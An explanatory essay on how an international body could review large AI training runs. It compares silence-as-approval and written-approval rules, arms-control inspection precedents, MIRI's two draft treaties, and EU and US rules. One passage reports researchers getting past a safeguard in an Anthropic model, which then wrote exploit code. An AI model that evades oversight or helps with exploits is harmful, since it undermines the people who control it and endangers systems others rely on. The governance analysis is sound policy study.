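# Objection or Approval: How an International Body Could Review AI Training Runs

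## Three designs, and what silence and split votes do under each

A training run is the computation that sets or changes the parameters of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine its output for a given input. During a run, computers feed the model batches of data and adjust the parameters slightly after each batch. The largest runs take weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

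Some researchers and campaigners want an international body to review the largest runs before they start. They reason that nobody can fully predict what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, and that once the parameters exist, anyone who gets hold of the file can copy it. Large runs also need so many chips and so much electricity that they are easier to find than most later uses of a model. Supporters think the body must be international because a government that held back only its own developers might lose ground to others. Sceptics reply that FLOP is a crude measure of danger, that a review would expose commercial and military secrets, and that governments would use it to slow down their rivals. The rules on deadlines and votes determine how easily one government could use a review to slow down another.

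No such body exists. Its founders would have to decide what happens when it is late or cannot agree, and the answer is not obvious. One research institute has drafted two AI treaties, and the earlier one treats silence as approval while the later one requires written approval.

### Objection, approval and conditional approval

Here, "the reviewer" means the body that examines a proposed run, whether an official decides or member states vote. Under an objection-only design, the developer notifies the reviewer, waits for a fixed period, and may then start unless the reviewer has objected. Under an affirmative-approval design, the developer may not start until the reviewer approves, however long that takes. A conditional approval holds only while the developer meets stated safeguards, such as a cap on FLOP, protection of the parameters against theft, or pauses for testing at agreed points.

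The designs differ most visibly in their default outcome, which is what happens if the reviewer makes no decision. The run goes ahead under objection only, but waits under affirmative approval. Lawyers call the first outcome deemed approval, because the reviewer's silence counts as approval.

Conditional approval needs a default for when the reviewer is silent on the original application, and another for when it is silent months later, after the developer has sent in test results from an agreed pause and wants to continue. The two defaults can differ. A treaty could require an explicit yes to start a run, then let it continue past each pause unless the reviewer objects.

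### Four choices inside each design

Choosing between "objection" and "approval" settles only what silence means, and drafters still have three more choices to make.

One design choice is how many votes the reviewer needs to act. A threshold such as two thirds is incomplete unless the rules specify whether it is a share of all members or only of those that attend and vote. If it is a share of all members, an absent state has the same effect as one that votes against, whatever the reviewer is voting on.

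Drafters must also decide who supplies the evidence. Lawyers call this duty the burden of production and distinguish it from the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the matter undecided. A developer might have to file a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, before the waiting period begins, while the reviewer could stop the run only by showing that it was too dangerous. The developer would then carry the burden of production and the reviewer the burden of persuasion. Affirmative approval usually puts both burdens on the developer, but it does not have to. If the reviewer must approve every run unless it finds a danger on a fixed list, the run cannot start until the reviewer responds, but the reviewer must approve it when the evidence of danger is inconclusive.

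The period allowed for a decision, or review clock, also matters, as do the rules for extending or restarting it. A reviewer that can extend its own deadline without limit effectively has an approval power, because the developer must wait as long as the reviewer likes. The same is true of a reviewer that can suspend a request indefinitely by placing a hold, without finally refusing it. If the clock starts when the developer files an incomplete application, the developer gains by leaving things out.

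### One divided council, three results

Suppose the reviewer is a council of 15 states that needs 8 votes to act. A developer applies to start a run. Seven members want it to go ahead, five want to stop it, and three abstain.

If the council must approve the run, the seven supporters are one vote short and the run cannot start. If the council can only object, the five opponents are three votes short and the run starts when the deadline passes. The votes are the same in both cases, but the three abstentions decide the result because they count against the run under the first rule and in its favour under the second.

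In this council, the two rules can give different results only when members abstain or are absent. When all 15 members vote yes or no, a run with fewer than 8 supporters has at least 8 opponents, so the two rules give the same result. More generally, if k votes make an objection in a body of n members and everyone votes, a run can start only when at least n − k + 1 members support it. With n = 15 and k = 8, that number is 8, the same as for majority approval. With k = 5 it is 11, and with k = 1 it is all 15.

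So an objection rule can be much stricter than majority approval. If a single objection can block a training run, one opponent defeats fourteen supporters. Under such a rule, any one member of the UN committee that supervised sanctions on Iraq could hold up a contract.

| Rule in a council of 15 | 7 for, 5 against, 3 abstain | 14 for, 1 against | Nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by 8 votes | Run blocked | Run starts | Run blocked |
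| Objection by 8 votes | Run starts | Run starts | Run starts |
| Objection by any one member | Run blocked | Run blocked | Run starts |

Under the single-member rule, one government's objection stops a run, but the run starts if no government has the staff to read the application. Under majority approval, a run can start despite considerable dissent, but not if most members fail to respond.

An objection also need not be final. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a 1996 agreement to ban all nuclear explosions, has a short procedure for technical changes to parts of its protocol and to the protocol's annexes, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. The Executive Council, a committee of member states, recommends that the members adopt or reject a change, and the recommendation stands if no state objects within 90 days. If one state objects,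 the full conference of member states decides. A single state can therefore force a vote but cannot veto the recommendation. A treaty on AI training could likewise treat one member's objection as a demand that the whole council review the run and vote.

### Choosing what silence means

No rules can guarantee that the reviewer decides in time, so the drafters have to choose which mistake they would rather risk. Comparing expected losses makes the choice explicit. Let p be the chance that a run on which the reviewer has not decided is dangerous, and H the harm a dangerous run would do. Let r be the chance that someone stops a dangerous run in time after it has started, and D the loss from delaying a safe one.

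If silence means approval, the expected cost is the chance that the run is dangerous, times the chance that nobody stops it, times the harm: p(1 − r)H. If silence means refusal, the expected cost is the chance that the run was safe times the cost of the delay: (1 − p)D. Silence should therefore mean approval if

p(1 − r)H < (1 − p)D.

If p = 1% and nobody could stop the run once it had begun (r = 0), deemed approval makes sense only when 0.01 × H is less than 0.99 × D, which means H must be under 99D. If monitors would catch nine dangerous runs in ten, r is 0.9 and the limit rises to 990D. If a delay would cost 100 million dollars, the possible harm must be below 9.9 billion dollars in the first case and 99 billion in the second.

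A treaty can affect r more than the other three quantities. Inspectors raise r if they can monitor a run while it is under way and have the authority to switch off the chips. It stays near zero if the danger is theft of the parameters, or if nobody checks the run after it starts. A treaty with weak monitoring therefore has more reason to require explicit approval before a run starts.

The formula's most obvious weakness is that people disagree about p and H by large factors. When r = 0, someone who puts p at 0.1% will accept deemed approval up to a harm of 999D, while someone who puts it at 10% will accept it only up to 9D. Even if both agree that H is about 500D, they will reach opposite conclusions. People who think a run could cause a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation will reject deemed approval at any ordinary cost of delay, unless they also believe that p is tiny or that r is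 very close to 1. The inequality does not settle that dispute, but it shows which number the two sides disagree about.

The value of p also depends on why the reviewer has not decided. If the reviewer handles applications in order of arrival and has a backlog, the undecided runs are a representative sample of all runs. If it decides the easy cases and gets stuck on the hard ones, the undecided runs are more dangerous than average, and an estimate of p based on all runs will be too low.

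The default also changes how people behave, so p and D are not fixed in advance. Under deemed approval, a developer gains whenever the reviewer runs out of time, so it has a reason to file a bulky or confusing application and to answer questions late. Any cut in the reviewer's budget also lets more runs through unexamined. Under affirmative approval, the developer wants a quick decision and has good reason to send complete evidence, but the reviewer loses little by waiting. Its officials would expect far more blame for a disaster they had approved than for a delay, so another round of questions always looks prudent. A government that wants to slow a rival need only withhold its vote. Long delays may also tempt developers to start without applying, or to split a run into pieces too small to trigger review. The formula leaves out all of this, so its answer is best taken as a starting point,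 to check against how the parties are likely to respond.

### Two inspection rules from arms control

Arms control negotiators have fought over the same choice, and two treaties of the 1990s resolved it in opposite ways. In both, the question was whether international inspectors could visit a place where one state suspected another of cheating.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every member state has the right to request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The treaty's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the procedure. The requesting state sends its request at the same time to the Executive Council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. The Director-General starts preparations as soon as the request meets the formal requirements. The Council then has 12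 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only by a vote of three quarters of all its members, and only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the state facing inspection takes part in the decision, and the Council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors. The Council's decisions on ordinary matters of substance generally need only two thirds, according to the OPCW's page *Executive Council*.

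The Council has 41 members, so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection. Masahiko Asada, a Japanese scholar of international law, explains in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that members that stay away or abstain in effect support the inspection. The Council also debates whether the request is abusive, which leaves those opposing the inspection to make the case. Asada concluded that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically.

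The burden of evidence is split. The requesting state must supply the information behind its suspicion, opponents in the Council must persuade 31 members that the request is improper, and once the inspection begins, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. Although the inspection starts almost automatically, the inspected state keeps some protection. As Asada described, it can negotiate the boundary of the site and cover sensitive equipment, and inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they can enter the area named in the request.

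Under the test-ban treaty, silence has the opposite effect. A state that suspects a nuclear explosion can request an on-site inspection, and the 51-member Executive Council has 96 hours to decide. The inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour. Without them, preparations stop and the request lapses. An inspection therefore fails if 22 members oppose it, abstain or miss the meeting, whereas under the chemical treaty it goes ahead if 11 of the 41 members support it, abstain or miss the meeting.

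According to *Article IV*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the US analysis of the treaty, the 96 hours run from the original request, even if the requesting state then has to correct it. Correcting a faulty request therefore leaves the Council less time. The suspected state has 72 hours to explain itself. The US analysts thought this timing gave that state an incentive to answer promptly and thoroughly, because if it delayed, the Council could approve an inspection that such an answer would have made unnecessary.

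Negotiators called the two models "red light" and "green light". Under a red-light rule, an inspection proceeds unless the Council stops it. Under a green-light rule, it waits for the Council's approval. The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, a chapter of its 1997 report *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, describes which states favored each model. The United States, supported by most Western delegations, wanted inspectors on the ground before the traces of an explosion faded, and preferred a red-light rule under which only a majority of the Council could stop an inspection. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and a number of non-aligned states feared that rivals would use inspections to harass them or to spy on military sites. They wanted inspections to require approval from two thirds or three quarters of the Council.

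These positions fit the inequality above if p is the chance that the suspicion is justified, H the harm of missing a secret test, r the chance of exposing the test some other way, and D the harm to an innocent state of letting foreign inspectors in. Washington put most weight on H and argued that evidence would disappear during slow voting, while Beijing put most weight on D.

Model treaties from Australia and Iran set different voting rules for the two phases of an inspection. A short first phase would go ahead by default, but a longer and more intrusive one would need a two-thirds vote in favour. Australia also varied the rule for the first phase according to the evidence. If the request relied on data from the treaty's own worldwide sensor network, the inspection would proceed unless two thirds of the Council voted against it. If it relied only on a state's own intelligence, two thirds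 would have to vote in favour. Iran would have accepted requests based on the shared network alone, and stopping the first phase would have taken a three-quarters vote.

Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, proposed a green light with a simple majority, which the Americans disliked but said they could accept. China refused because the treaty's general rules required a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three fifths. In August 1996, after China's ambassador made clear that his country could not otherwise sign, the United States accepted a threshold of 30 votes out of 51, four more than a bare majority and just under three fifths.

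Technical need does not explain why the chemical treaty has a red-light rule and the nuclear test ban has a green-light rule. Asada cited experts who thought that traces of chemical weapons production would survive thorough cleaning, whereas some signs of a nuclear explosion are short-lived. On that ground alone, the case for an automatic start was stronger for nuclear tests. The test-ban rule owes more to the final bargaining, when a state whose signature the others needed held out for a higher threshold.

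The negotiators did not apply the green light throughout. Once the Council has approved an inspection, the default changes from step to step.

| Step in a test-ban inspection | Votes needed, out of 51 | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 30 in favour | No inspection |
| Continue after the first progress report, due within 25 days | 26 against, to stop it | Inspection continues |
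| Drill for radioactive samples | 26 in favour | No drilling |
| Extend beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | 26 in favour | Inspection ends on schedule |
| End early, on the inspectors' recommendation | 34 against, to keep it going | Inspection ends |

If the Council stays silent, a modest activity continues, but a more intrusive one is not permitted. Silence also lets the inspectors leave when they want to. The Council has only 72 hours to decide each step after the start, so it cannot leave a team waiting in the field by delaying. A conditional approval for a training run could work the same way. After a satisfactory report, training would continue at the approved scale by default, but any increase in scale would need an explicit vote.

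Neither inspection rule has much of a track record. When Asada wrote, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. Robert Mathews, another contributor to the same volume, reports that some people had expected at least three or four requests a year in the early years. Governments with suspicions preferred to ask for clarification. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it, and not all have. The texts and the negotiating record are good evidence of what governments feared from each default, but poor evidence of how often a council would block a justified request or allow an abusive one.

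In both treaties, the default applies to inspections, which are the safeguard. The dangerous activity, making chemical weapons or exploding a nuclear device, is illegal whatever the Council does. In a review of AI training runs, the default would apply to the activity that may be dangerous, so a red-light rule that is cautious for inspections would be permissive for training runs. A government that wanted caution in both cases could consistently ask that data centre inspections go ahead unless the council stops them and that training runs wait until the council approves them.

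## One institute's two draft treaties: approval by silence, then written approval

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published two draft treaties on AI training in the autumn of 2025. Both would stop governments and companies from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task, until researchers can do it safely. MIRI's staff think superintelligence built with present methods would most likely kill everyone. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued this in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website carries the earlier treaty.

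MIRI's technical governance team wrote both treaties. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* credits the team with the September draft, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says the drafters were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law and meant the text as an illustration. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text of the later treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) dates to November 2025. The two drafts share whole paragraphs word for word, but they have opposite rules for a reviewer that stays silent.

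### The limits both drafts share

Both drafts ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP go to a reviewer, and smaller runs need no review. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of a model after its initial training. MIRI's *Article II*, which contains the September definitions, also counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. The ceiling is there because anyone can download many of the existing large models, and a treaty can stop large modifications to them but not their use.

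According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, cost about 500,000 dollars in total in 2025. These chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the upper limit. That limit is a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by then. The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but used FLOP as a stand-in. It set the limit below the level at which it expects models to be dangerous, given the algorithms of 2025.

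The reviewer would therefore spend its time on runs that the drafters consider probably harmless. This helps explain why people who fear extinction could propose approval by silence, since the case for it depends on a very small chance that an undecided run is dangerous. That chance could grow as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The team's main answer is a ban on research that would make training more efficient.

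To test both drafts, suppose a company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100 chips. The chips are rated at 989 trillion operations per second each, or 9.89 × 10¹⁷ together, so the run would take about 506,000 seconds, or just under six days. At half the rated speed it would take about twelve days. The run qualifies for review only because the model is new. The same amount of further training on an existing model would be five times the post-training ceiling.

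### The September draft: silence for 30 days

The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The company's government must report the training run to the agency before the run starts. Under MIRI's *Article IV: AI Training*, the report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the government must give agency staff supervised access to all the data. The agency can ask for any other document. It approves in advance a set of small changes that the company may make to the training procedure during the run. It must not share what it learns with other governments unless it finds a violation.

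The agency then has 30 days to respond. "Nonresponse by the ISIA after 30 days constitutes approval", but the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. Governments may appeal "excessive delays" to the agency's director or its Executive Council.

The applicant clearly carries the burden of production, although it does not have to file a safety case. The burden of persuasion is harder to place. The only ground the draft states for refusing a run is that agency staff did not get sufficient access to the data. On a narrow reading, an agency that has seen everything must let the run start, even if its staff dislike what they saw. On a broad reading, the agency can refuse for any reason connected with the treaty's purpose, and inadequate access is only the one the drafters spelled out. The broad reading fits better with the requirement to hand over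 all the code, which would be odd if the agency could do nothing about its contents. But a government whose company was refused would argue for the narrow one.

A separate clause on exemptions lets two thirds of the Council grant "a presumption of approval" to activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Since silence already means approval for everyone, this presumption must add something else, most plausibly that the agency would need a good reason to refuse. If so, the agency could refuse ordinary applicants without a good reason, which also supports the broad reading.

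After a run starts, the agency may monitor it and demand checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intermediate stages. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause until it considers the run safe to continue. The draft does not define "worrisome", so the agency has wide discretion here, whichever reading of the refusal clause is right.

The Council has 15 members. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten go to states elected on a geographic basis. Under MIRI's *Article III*, each member has one vote and none has a veto. Ten members make a quorum. The Council seeks consensus on matters of substance, and if it has none after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. If ten members are present and all vote, six votes are enough. Abstentions count for neither side,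 so a run would pass with the split of seven, five and three that blocked it in the earlier example. The Council supervises the agency's staff and hears appeals, but it does not normally vote on individual runs.

### Whether unlimited extensions amount to an approval rule

An agency that wants to stop a run can keep extending the 30-day period, and it does not have to identify a danger in its notices. US officials who reviewed new medicines once gained similar power by restarting a 60-day clock.

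The appeal is a weak check on delay. Only governments can bring one, so a company whose government is indifferent has no remedy. The draft has no test for when a delay becomes excessive and no deadline for hearing the appeal. A government can appeal to the director, who heads the staff causing the delay, or to the Council. If the Council applies its usual voting rule, a tie leaves the delay in place, so the government that wants the run to start has to win a majority, much as it would under affirmative approval.

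Going ahead during an extension would be dangerous for the company. Under the September definitions, AI development is presumed to aim at creating superintelligence if it lacks explicit authorisation and breaches the treaty's limits on training. The company's government could argue that starting without approval does not breach a "limit", but other governments would meanwhile be treating the company as if it were trying to build superintelligence.

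Even so, the extension rule differs from an approval rule when the agency does nothing. If the agency has no budget, or so many vacancies that nobody opens the file, it sends no notices and the run starts on day 30. In a working agency, staff would presumably extend the cases that worried them, so the runs that started without a notice would mostly be ones they had found unremarkable or had never looked at. The unremarkable runs are probably safer than average, but nobody could know much about the unexamined ones.

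The September draft doesn't say what happens when the agency is divided. It gives "the ISIA" the power to extend the review without naming an official or requiring a vote. A divided agency would delay the run if any senior reviewer can send the notice, but would let it start if the notice needs a majority of the Council. So the draft would work as an approval rule if the reviewer is both attentive and determined, and as an objection rule if it is neither. A sentence naming who can extend the review, and for how long, would do more than the 30-day figure to settle which kind of rule it is.

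### The November draft: two signatures and no deadline

The November draft replaces the ISIA with a coalition led by the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and an Executive Council oversees it. At first the Council's only members are the United States and China, though it can admit others. Its own decisions need consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

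Governments must still report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, with all the code and data. But now on-site inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve the run in writing before it can start. Either can refuse or require changes. The inspectors have no deadline, so their silence does not count as approval.

The inspectors' one definite task is to check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body. The whitelist helps enforce the ban on research, because an unfamiliar algorithm in the code would suggest that someone had broken the ban. A company with a new training method would need another approval before the inspectors arrived. The technical body would have to add the method to the whitelist, and either Council member could veto the addition.

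Article IV allows either inspector to withhold approval without giving reasons, even when a company has passed the whitelist test, so the applicant carries both burdens. A government can demand an explanation, which must come within five days, and can then ask the Council to step in. But the Council acts by consensus, so the state that refused to sign can block any action because it is a member.

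The rule affects countries differently. An American company needs a Chinese signature and a Chinese company needs an American one, so each government has some reason to be reasonable about the other's runs. A company in Brazil or France needs both signatures, and its government has no comparable approval to withhold. If France joined the Council, it would gain a veto over the technical body, but it would not gain an inspector's signature unless the members also amended Article IV. Third countries would also lose some secrecy, because the technical body must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing, whereas the ISIA was to keep reports of lawful runs to itself.

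The power to require changes makes this a conditional approval rule as well. If the American and Chinese inspectors demand incompatible changes, the run cannot start, because the draft has no procedure for reconciling them.

### Cancelling a pause

Once a run is under way, the November draft becomes much less strict. The technical body has the same power to order a pause as the ISIA had, but on the plain wording either the United States or China could cancel the order, because Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for pauses. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the body can act fast, "though these decisions must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member".

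A government that wanted to keep the pause in force could argue that the veto does not apply to it, for two reasons. A neighbouring clause refers to a veto over the technical body's "recommendations", and an order to stop is not a recommendation. The drafters also mentioned the veto again in the clauses on exemptions and on changes to the FLOP limits, but not in the clause on pauses. Neither argument looks strong enough to defeat a general rule about "decisions". It is less clear whether the company must stop while the Council members decide. If it must, a vetoed order still delays the run by a few hours or days. If the order takes effect only once both members have declined to veto it, a six-day run might finish first.

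Other parts of the treaty do not fill the gap. The technical body can require a data centre to switch off chips when inspectors cannot verify how it is using them, but a member can veto that decision too. The Council may be able to disable chips remotely, and it can find a government in violation, but it needs consensus for both. Article XII lets individual states take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against anyone they credibly suspect of trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. A run that stayed under the ceiling and had both inspectors' signatures would be poor evidence of such an attempt.

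The best remaining tool is the emergency power of the Director-General, who heads the technical body. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the FLOP limits immediately, and the change lasts 30 days, five times the length of the example run, before it needs the Council's approval. Cutting the ceiling to 10²³ FLOP would make that run illegal and oblige the host government to halt it. But this works only if no member can veto the change during those 30 days, which seems likely from the wording but isn't certain. The new ceiling would also apply to every other run of that size.

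Since either inspector can require changes to a run, the Chinese inspector could guard against this problem by signing on condition that the American company stops whenever the technical body tells it to. The condition should still hold after a veto, because the veto cancels decisions of the technical body, not conditions set by the other state. The drafters do not discuss this possibility, and it depends on the inspector thinking of it every time.

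Under the September draft, no single government could cancel a pause. A state that wanted to protect its company would need a majority in a council of 15, assuming that the Council's general oversight includes the power to overturn such orders. The September draft is therefore more lenient than the November draft before a run starts but stricter afterwards. In the earlier inequality, the November veto lowers r, the chance of stopping a dangerous run in time, whenever a Council member wants the run to continue. That strengthens the case for requiring explicit approval at the start, but the drafters could also fix this flaw by exempting pause orders from the veto.

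### The six-day run under each draft

If the reviewers are prompt, the choice of draft makes almost no difference. A six-day run approved on the fifth day after the report finishes around day 11 under either text. The agency in the September draft has 30 days to examine the run, which seems generous, but the time needed depends less on the length of the run than on the amount of code and data to inspect.

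Under the first draft, if the ISIA never replies, the company starts on day 30 and finishes around day 36. If the ISIA sends a notice of extension on day 29, the company waits, and its government must decide whether to appeal. Under the November draft, the company cannot start while even one required signature is missing. Both drafts let data centres keep running existing models in the meantime, so the chips need not stand idle. That makes delay less of a problem for the owner of the chips, but not for a company that needs the new model.

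| What happens | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve on day 5 | Run ends around day 11 | Run ends around day 11 |
| Reviewers never respond | Run starts on day 30 | Run never starts |
| Reviewers keep asking for time | Run waits, subject to appeal | Run waits, with no useful appeal |
| Only the US or China opposes the run | That state cannot refuse it alone | Run never starts |
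| Staff order a pause on the third day of training, and the US or China objects | Pause stands unless the Council overturns it | Pause probably falls |

A short run causes the most trouble in the last row. By the end of the third day, the company has completed about half the training, and staff have three days left to obtain a checkpoint, test it and agree that the results are worrying. If they fail, the company has a finished model, and the pause power no longer applies because it covers training rather than use. Most of the protection for runs that last only days therefore has to come from the review beforehand. Scher and colleagues make a related point in response to the objection that governments could wait and pause later. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, which would take far more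 intrusive monitoring.

### Reasons for the change, and objections

MIRI does not appear to have explained why it gave up approval by silence. The November paper's long section on the reasons for the plan's design covers the ban on research, the length of the halt and the tracking of chips, but not the 30-day rule. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given shortly before the book came out, a member of the team mentioned a forthcoming paper and warned that "the content might change", without saying which parts.

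In one version of the paper, the commentary defends "requiring reporting but not approval" for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP as a fair balance between the benefits of training and the need to prevent dangerous models. This contradicts Article IV of the same paper, which requires written approval. Another version leaves that sentence of the commentary out. Most likely, the team rewrote the article and overlooked the commentary, which would mean that the approval rule was added late in the drafting.

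The treaty's new structure may reflect the low trust that Scher and colleagues expect between the parties. They believe that the United States and China would each insist on verifying compliance for themselves. David Abecassis, one of the co-authors, has described the agreement as a defensive coalition of the kind that former enemies form against an urgent common threat. Such rivals would hardly accept that a missed deadline at a shared agency could let the other side train a model. Written approval may also have seemed easy to add, since inspectors would already be on site and could sign a form. These motives are inferred from the treaty's design, though, and states could verify compliance for themselves by inspecting runs, without the power to block them.

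Much of the criticism of the book is about treaties in general. Online critics have objected that no treaty could guarantee that nobody ever builds superintelligence, and that only something close to a world government might. Scher and colleagues reply that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress other developers if leaders became worried enough. They concede that leaders are not that worried now, and propose an earlier stage in which the two countries would only notify each other of major training runs, with no power to approve or refuse them.

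They also address the objection that the plan would help authoritarian governments because it centralises chips, monitors training and keeps track of researchers. They mainly reply that superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more, and add that multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse. Their draft's approval rule is in tension with narrow powers and transparency, because an inspector can refuse any run in the reviewed range without giving a reason.

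## AI rules in force and other proposals for AI

Neither the European Union nor the US federal government requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. Most of the plans that company heads and officials debated in 2026 concern release, when a developer lets outsiders use a finished model. A reviewer at that stage can test the model, while a reviewer before training has only a plan, the code and perhaps some smaller models that the developer has already built. But a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

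### Europe: notice first, measures afterwards

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if the models carry "systemic risk". Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of training, ten times the size above which MIRI would ban a run. Under Article 52 of the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan the size of a large run in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer can continue the run without a reply.

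The law puts the burden of proof on the developer. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a developer that disagrees must send arguments with its notice to show that the model is an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the presumption stands, and the developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

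When the Commission wants to intervene, the burden shifts from the developer to the Commission. It can demand documents and test the model itself, and Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a developer to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

These powers concern the model's place on the European market, and Article 93 does not mention halting a training run. They would have little effect on a company that trained a model in Texas and never offered it in Europe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows the Act, applies its risk assessments to models that OpenAI has released. It applies them to internally used models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

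### The United States: access by invitation

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets out a voluntary American process. President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and works with the government to choose those partners.

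Government officials who find something alarming can ask the developer to hold back the release, but the order gives them no power to require it. If the 30 days pass without a government response, the release goes ahead. Neither side carries a burden of persuasion, because the government has no decision to make. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models, and "development" is broad enough to include training.

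The test is also narrow. The Congressional Research Service's briefing on the order, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Only hacking ability counts towards coverage, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus would not qualify on that ground.

Ten days after the signing, the government stopped two models by other means. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers, gives the dates, and the South African news site TechCentral gives the background. Researchers at Amazon had got past a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, they only asked it to read some code and fix the flaws. It identified vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code to exploit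 them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 under export controls, which were designed for physical goods. The government also directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American organisations and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the restrictions, although organisations outside the United States still could not use Mythos. Fable 5's users had lost access for up to 18 days. Anthropic argued that weaker rival models could do the same things, and complained that it had to negotiate without an agreed procedure.

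In effect, the government had used an objection power with no deadline for review and no standard of proof. It did not have to show how dangerous the models were, and Anthropic could not know what evidence would end the ban. Just Security's essay *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* takes its title from this gap. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned that officials could now use export controls against any company that "becomes inconvenient". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about hacking led officials to improvise again that summer, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that they privately admit a wholly hands-off approach cannot last.

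The June order had kept the government from refusing a release in advance, but it did not limit the government's other powers. The government instead refused after release, when customers had already started to rely on the models, and this cut off many people whom the directive did not cover. Slaughter and May advises companies that depend on a single American provider to prepare for another interruption.

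### Company heads propose tests before release

Two days before the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for binding rules on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Comparing them to aircraft, he proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies planes in the United States. Models would have to undergo testing and audits, and the agency could block or reverse a release. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists what the independent testers would look for: help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner.

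Anthropic (2026) published a framework to go with the essay. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company could therefore train a model of any size without supervision if it kept its revenue and research budget below those figures. The framework's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from developing or storing a model. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* requests that governments have the power to "block or deter dangerous deployments", so a dangerous training run could finish before the agency had anything to block.

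Amodei's comparison suggests that the developer should carry the burden of persuasion, since a manufacturer has to show that a plane meets the standard before an airline may fly passengers in it. A power to block "dangerous" deployments, on its own, would suggest that the agency has to show the danger. Whichever side carries the burden would lose when the tests are inconclusive, which could happen often with current tests.

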